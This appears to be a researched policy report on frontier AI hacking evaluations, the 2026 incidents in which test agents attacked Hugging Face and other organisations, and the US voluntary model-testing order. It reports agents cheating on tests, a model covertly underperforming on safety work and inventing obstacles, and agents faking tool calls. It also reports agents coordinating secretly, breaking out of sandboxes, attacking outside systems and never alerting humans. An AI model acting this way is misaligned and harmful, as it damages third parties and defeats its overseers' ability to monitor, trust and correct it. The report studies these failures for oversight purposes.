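Some models cheat, which can raise their scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it examined tried actions in hacking tests that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models searched the internet for solutions, probed the scoring software for the answer or attacked machines that were not part of the test. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, which triggered a security alert.

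AISI reads the records of its runs by hand and believes its published scores include no successful cheating. Asking the models would not have been reliable, because they did not consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Testers working to a release date may not have time to check by hand. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities.

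Scores also depend on how many tokens the testers pay for. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit on its puzzles so that it can compare new models with old ones, but says this understates what the new ones can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens. A state or a rich criminal group could pay for more tokens than the testers did.

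A lawmaker could not tell from even a perfectly accurate score whether a model does more harm than good, because defenders use the same ability as attackers. When AISI tested several frontier models on a copy of its own research platform, each found something worth fixing. Security depends on who gets the ability first and how quickly they use it. AISI estimates that defenders have about 4 to 7 months before an open-weight model gives attackers the hacking skill of today's best closed models. Organisations that install updates slowly may waste much of that time.

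### How a dangerous model can pass

A test can also make a model look safer than it is, most often because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. They may have used poor tools, stopped too early or mistaken a refusal for inability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, refused some of AISI's tasks until AISI asked again a few times. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who has downloaded a model can spend months trying to get more out of it.

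Similarly, AISI was careful in April not to treat Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. If a regulator had drawn that conclusion, the newer version's results would soon have contradicted it.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, and it says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The problem is worse for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, and the model could complete most of them only by breaking out. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The fall may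 reflect better training, but the model's greater suspicion may also have contributed. Anthropic also draws on other evidence, including reviews of how the model behaves in everyday use inside the company.

It is difficult to make a test look like real life. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox after taking precautions to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

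Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is the hardest case to detect. OpenAI told Astra to underperform and avoid detection, and it did both. Its written reasoning also contains less incriminating material than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the test showed that it can sandbag, but not whether it tends to do so unprompted.

Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Its staff had watched the model drop solutions that worked and make up obstacles. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research into AI capabilities, but about 10%, more than a third less, when it was described as safety research. GPT-5.6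 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and said that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. It found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, but did not find the exact cause.

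None of this shows that Astra held back on hacking tests, and its steep gains on them make a large shortfall unlikely. But asking a model to break into a network is the kind of request that might raise ethical doubts. OpenAI found the problem only by presenting the same work in two ways and comparing the results. Most hacking tests present a task once, so a shortfall of this kind would look like a lack of ability. Testers could make the same comparison with fairly little effort.

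### Whether any test covers many agents at once

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers at the University of Illinois had one agent plan an attack and send specialist agents to carry it out. On a small set of real software flaws, the team of agents did up to about four times as well as earlier single agents. The result is weak evidence about today's models, which can plan over many more steps without help than the now obsolete models in the study.

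Newer comparisons tend to look at designs rather than measured performance. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, review nine single-agent and eleven multi-agent systems for penetration testing, which is hacking with the owner's permission. They conclude that teams are better at dividing work and handling long tasks, but are more complex and give outsiders more ways to interfere. They also mention a team-based system that still completed few of its subtasks because it kept choosing the wrong strategy. OpenAI's laboratory tests used a team of up to 64 agents, but the company published no single-agent run for comparison. So there is good evidence that teams can do a great deal, but surprisingly little public evidence of how much the teamwork adds.

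The puzzles and ranges described by AISI, OpenAI and Irregular measure whether a system reaches the goal its testers set. They do not record whether agents in separate test runs, without anyone organising them, find each other, share what they learn or start working toward something else. The closest existing tests measure whether a model exceeds its instructions, not whether agents coordinate. In September, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, which shows how much such results depend on the scenario.

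Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, explain why testing agents one at a time is not enough. They reviewed 240 testing practices and found that established methods assume a system's behaviour follows from the behaviour of its parts. But some behaviour appears only when agents work together, and investigators may be unable to trace it to any one of them. The paper is about military systems, but its argument also applies to hacking tests. A useful test would have to run many agents at once, let them communicate, and compare the results with runs in which they could not. OpenAI came close to running that experiment by accident in July 2026, while testing agents it believed were isolated from one another.

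## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark built from known software flaws. Each agent had to use a specific flaw to break into a specific program and retrieve the flag inside. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

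About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both models ran with their hacking filters off, as is usual in such tests.

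ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks have no solution because the specified flaw cannot be exploited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents had enough budget to run for days, which gave those stuck on impossible tasks time to look for another way to pass.

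### Warnings that OpenAI missed

Agents had started exchanging messages two months earlier. They could install software from an internal server. On 12 May, during training, one agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Others found notes on the server and added their own. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access.

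On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and investigators found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and replaced it, which incidentally erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July.

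OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. It also says that its best monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the incident. The June alert did reach people, but they let the run continue. Under rules OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

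### From a message board to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on the rebuilt server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a method for working out the correct flag for every task. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents spent the next several days trying to get around the check they expected, and attacked another company as part of that effort.

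The agents organised themselves. One agent with a large budget took over from the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments. The reviewers sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid ruining each other's experiments, but sometimes ignored them. Some volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own run but would give the others information. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to go ahead because the result would help hundreds of others.

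The agents first got from OpenAI's systems to the internet through a zero-day vulnerability in the software server. On 9 July they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Early on 11 July the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data.

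Once a second agent had confirmed the flaw and posted it on the board, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects, and about 700 took part in the attack overall. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and some private data.

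At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the reviewers' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Two companies, one attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with a system that uses AI to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. By then the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and had reported the attack to the police.

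Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help them work through more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards, which did not restrict the attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face did not take this as an argument against safeguards, but it advised other defenders to have their own model ready before they need one. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer limits on security work. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

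OpenAI did not yet know it was involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert went off inside OpenAI's network, where agents had broken into a research cluster and gained administrator control. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had used keys that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week earlier.

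OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is accurate for the intrusion into OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI then let in three outside reviewers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

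Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To check that the set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimate that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The reviewers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had used a dishonest description to disguise malicious code. The reviewers caught no deliberate lies, but are not confident that they would have noticed them. The broad figures are fairly reliable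 because the reviewers could check many of them against the raw messages, but the classifications of what agents intended are less reliable.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls, where the record of what a command did was false. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the reviewers acknowledge that skilful fakes would have been harder to find. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

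OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the reviewers found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The report and the review may describe different records. If they describe the same ones, investigators of a future incident cannot simply trust a transcript, and the systems that OpenAI is building to monitor agents face the same problem.

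OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether there was a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The reviewers could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They also disclose that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers. The review is strong evidence about what the agents did in those weeks, but it was not meant to assess how well OpenAI had handled them.

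### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and Hugging Face had reached the same view. The reviewers concluded instead that the agents mostly wanted information about the scorer, since many already had a correct flag or were confident that their task was impossible. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

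To test this, the reviewers had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The reviewers did not have time to check the classifications closely, and the two motives overlap because a record of another agent's run might contain both solutions and information about the scorer. Some agents had no clear plan and were looking for anything useful to share. The classifier found a wish to help other agents in 21 cases.

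The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part. One agent in a group that was breaking into a company vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person.

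None of the roughly 1,200 agents tried to tell a human what was happening, though a single report could have ended the attack. The reviewers searched all the transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered telling one. Some agents thought reporting was not part of their task or saw no way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes to use AI agents to police each other.

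### Other incidents in 2026

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, other OpenAI agents had left messages for each other on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the agents were doing timed exercises in finding information online, in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it.

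The software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and began deleting them. In mid-June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The agents saw the deletions and made backup copies. The moderator spent tens of hours removing pages by hand, according to Business Today (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names. One agent may have used several names, so 3,700 isn't a count of agents.

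The moderator took the posts for spam. In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found out what was behind them and told Reuters. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki did not belong in its incident report because it had no connection with Hugging Face. This is a weak defence, because the technical report covers other agent activity that OpenAI considers unconnected with the attack, including the use of exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. According to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. Within days of the story, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites, and volunteers were still finding others, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the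 open web* (2026).

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was on because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

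The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had considered that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that its victim was real.

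Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as people intend. That description is fair for the internal model and partly fair for Mythos 5, but much less so for Opus 4.7, which by the end was attacking a company it had identified as real. Anthropic also notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

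Meta's case came to light in early August. A source told the reporter Jyoti Mann that a Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Irregular was again the testing partner, and CTV News reported that Meta told reporters a configuration error by Irregular had given the model internet access. Irregular said the model had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta did not name the victim, but it told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

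| Incident | Did agents coordinate? | What opened the way | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI), July | Yes, about 700 in the attack | Agents exploited unknown flaws, after staff had let earlier warnings pass | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later |
| German wiki (OpenAI), May to July | Yes, by posting on the wiki | Agents found a way to write where they should only have been able to read | A moderator saw spam, and outside researchers identified its source |
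| Three organisations (Anthropic), from April | Anthropic describes none | A misunderstanding left the internet on | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's case |
| Unnamed company (Meta), disclosed in August | Meta described none | A testing partner's configuration error | Press reports and Meta made it public |

According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which AI companies' agents defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Most of these may not involve an attack. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards, which makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to one research model.

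### Did the agents only do what they were built to do?

OpenAI had switched off its safeguards, told a persistent model to hack, given it impossible problems and left it running for days. On one view, the result therefore shows more about the experiment than about AI. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach mainly distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them permitted, and argues that 17,600 actions do not by themselves make a rogue AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but the individual steps were not. It recommends established remedies, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and using short-lived credentials.

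OpenAI's own experiments give this some support. When the company reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products would have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not prevent an attack on this scale. By a crude calculation, it would leave seven of 700 attackers, and this attack depended on a handful of discoveries that a few agents shared with the rest. OpenAI also measured the reduction after the attack, in a test it had designed with this incident in mind.

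The agents were told to attack the test programs, but OpenAI had not authorised them to touch Hugging Face, and their reasoning shows that they understood this. An instruction to hack also doesn't explain the wiki, whose agents were looking up facts, or the message boards that appeared during ordinary training in May. Anthropic's agents have a better excuse, because they had been told in their prompts that everything around them was part of the exercise.

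Nobody told the agents to find each other, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. But it had trained the research model to work in teams using a tool designed for that purpose, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was absent. Training also rewarded some agents that had used improvised channels. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This training helps explain the behaviour and perhaps makes it easier to reduce. It also means that other developers who train agents to cooperate should expect something similar.

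The reviewers could not determine how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was distraction. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, because certain experiments required an agent to sacrifice its own run. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. At Hugging Face, the clearest effect of the coordination was that each discovery spread to hundreds of agents within hours.

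The agents did little damage compared with what their access allowed. They took limited private data from Hugging Face and changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a release. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The damage was limited partly because one agent, which held a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, declined to do so on ethical grounds, though it carried on with the attack. It was also partly luck, because the leading coordinators stopped for an unexplained reason more than a day before Hugging Face closed the last routes in. The agents were looking for information about a test, and agents trying to extort or destroy would have been far more dangerous with the same access.

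### When the test is the hazard

All these break-ins happened during the kind of safety or capability testing that legislators now want more of. Testers switch off a model's safeguards, so the sandbox is the main protection for everyone else. OpenAI's sandbox failed because agents found previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic's and Meta's failed because somebody had left a connection open.

Hiring specialists does not remove the risk and can add confusion. Anthropic and Irregular each had checks that might have caught the open connection, but neither used them well enough. AISI, a government tester, also had its own incident in July. Anthropic concluded that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in, and that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented its incidents.

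Some of the remedies, such as cutting off the internet, make tests less realistic. Monitoring every transcript as it is written takes computing power. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, which should help with the impossible tasks, provided the models don't learn to call hard tasks broken as well.

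An escape can also make a test's results misleading. If the agents had submitted the flags they worked out on the first night, OpenAI would have recorded the model as able to solve every task in ExploitGym, including those with no solution. That impossible score might have exposed the cheating, but if the agents had shared answers to only some of the tasks, their lower score would have looked like skill.

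Incidents also interrupt testing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and OpenAI removed ExploitGym from use. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. While a company's tests are halted, it knows less about the models it continues to train and sell. If a law had required a test result by a fixed date, a company that had halted its tests would have had to choose between missing the deadline and restarting the tests in an environment it did not yet trust.

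## The US government's voluntary testing programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, when officials in Washington were worried about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents began the test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. Under the order, developers may show the government their most capable models before release, and those that decline face no consequences. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot place new duties on private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power.

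### How the order works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up the programme. The agencies build classified benchmarks of hacking ability and choose a threshold. After consulting CISA and others, the NSA director decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on its training cost or its developer's revenue, so a dangerous model from a small company could qualify.

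A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count. If it would, the developer may give the agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's text places the 30 days before the partners get the model. Many news reports, including Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), place them before public release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, because under the reported timing the government would have seen it after they did.

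The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies cannot use it to delay a release after a bad result. No one can enforce the order in court either. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no claim under it, and neither does a member of the public if the agencies test nothing.

Earlier drafts of the order went further. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an unsigned version that would have made the review compulsory. A later draft was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off that day. According to the Miami Herald's *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026), he disliked parts of it and did not want to weaken the US in its competition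 with China.

The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the voluntary testing programme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

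The July attack exposed a bigger gap, because the order ties the government's access to a planned release and most of the agents ran on the research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The framework was not finished until August, but even if the programme had been fully working and every developer had taken part, government testers would not necessarily have had access to that model.

### CAISI's agreements

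The government was testing models before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, though the details later disappeared from the department's website. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

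The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. The NSA decides which models the order covers. In practice, CAISI has become the administration's main body for testing models, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. After Trump ordered the government on 29 September to call AI "super intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

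CAISSI is small for its job, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in América TeVé. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

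The centre also publishes less than it used to. In June the White House told it to stop releasing reports on advanced models, citing national security, according to Mahasenan's (2026) *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both are minor outlets, but the AP story supports their account, since members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped. The ban cannot have been total, because CAISI reported in July on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

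Secrecy weakens a voluntary testing scheme more than a compulsory one, because a voluntary scheme has no legal penalties. If the government published its results, a developer that skipped the tests or did badly would have to explain itself to customers and investors. Without published results, that pressure largely disappears.

### What is public about the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished by its deadline. Officials went through it with companies the next day. Officials do not plan to publish it, and only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The administration announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It later said it had agreed on a testing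 framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but by mid-October it had not released that framework either.

The companies involved have made different sets of commitments.

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | Named among companies taking part in the August framework talks | Signed the September accord described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
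| Google | Yes, May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, May 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes, May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | Not among the five | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not among the five | Yes | Yes |

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says outsiders cannot learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use, who the trusted partners are or how officials reach their decisions. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that usually wants more regulation, also objects to the secrecy and says the leaked parts of the framework do not seem to address many of the main safety concerns. The Next Web calls the result a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

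There are good reasons to keep some benchmarks secret. A benchmark loses its value if developers can train on the questions, as Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership*. An NSA benchmark might also reveal software flaws or methods that the agency wants to protect. But Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. His view is harder to defend for hacking tests than for most other tests, because publishing the tasks could help attackers as well as developers who want a high score.

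This argument supports withholding the test questions, but not the programme's rules, its list of participants or the number of models the government has tested.

As of December 2026, there is little public evidence of what the programme has achieved. The agencies finished the framework on time and briefed the largest developers. The administration has not publicly named a covered frontier model, described a result under the framework or identified a release that changed because of one. CAISSI's public work, such as the Kimi K3 tests and the chemistry benchmark, comes from its own programme and partnerships. The review may have led a developer to fix something before release, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

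### Gold Eagle and the backlog of flaws

The order also gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to deal with flaws in the software that AI attacks. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants do not get in each other's way, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps to distribute the patches. The White House has since launched Gold Eagle to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. The Next Web describes Gold Eagle as the part of the policy that finds vulnerabilities, and the framework as the part that classifies models.

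When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it reported that the model had found thousands of severe zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, more than 99% of which were still unpatched. In May, 35 House members from both parties asked Cairncross for a plan to handle the expected surge in vulnerability reports, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. They also wanted rules on which findings the government should publish, share only with trusted defenders or keep to itself.

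The clearinghouse can help even if the model review fails to catch a dangerous model before release, because patching a flaw closes it to every attacker, including one running an open-weight model that no American agency can recall. Its weakness is funding, since the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year.

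### Compulsion by another route

The administration has also used compulsory measures, placing temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls let the government require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners, and they need no new law on AI testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how this affects other companies' willingness to comply.

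The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview came out. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

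A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary programme knows that the government can cut off its customers by other means, which may well increase participation. The arrangement also gives companies less protection than a licensing law would, because a law can set out the test, the threshold and a right of appeal in advance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much institutional machinery it builds.

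Export controls are also a crude substitute for testing. They can stop a company from supplying a model abroad, but they do not show whether the model is safe, and they do little about a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

The administration's main argument is competition with China. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He thinks falling behind would itself be dangerous because adversaries would have better systems. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office and helps run Trump's AI task force, says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing down in America would not stop other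 countries from advancing.

This argument is stronger against a long review than against a compulsory one. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and AISI thinks they trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. A 90-day review would use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that lead, compared with a quarter at most for a 30-day review, and less if the developer ran the shorter review alongside its own final tests. Trump had some reason to object to the May draft, but his objection does not apply to a short mandatory test.

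The other advantage is cooperation, because testers need the developer's help to get the most out of a model, and a company that takes part willingly may give more than the legal minimum. Google and Anthropic welcomed the order, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right". The two companies that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography also told the government before they told the public in December, the kind of early warning the administration hopes for.

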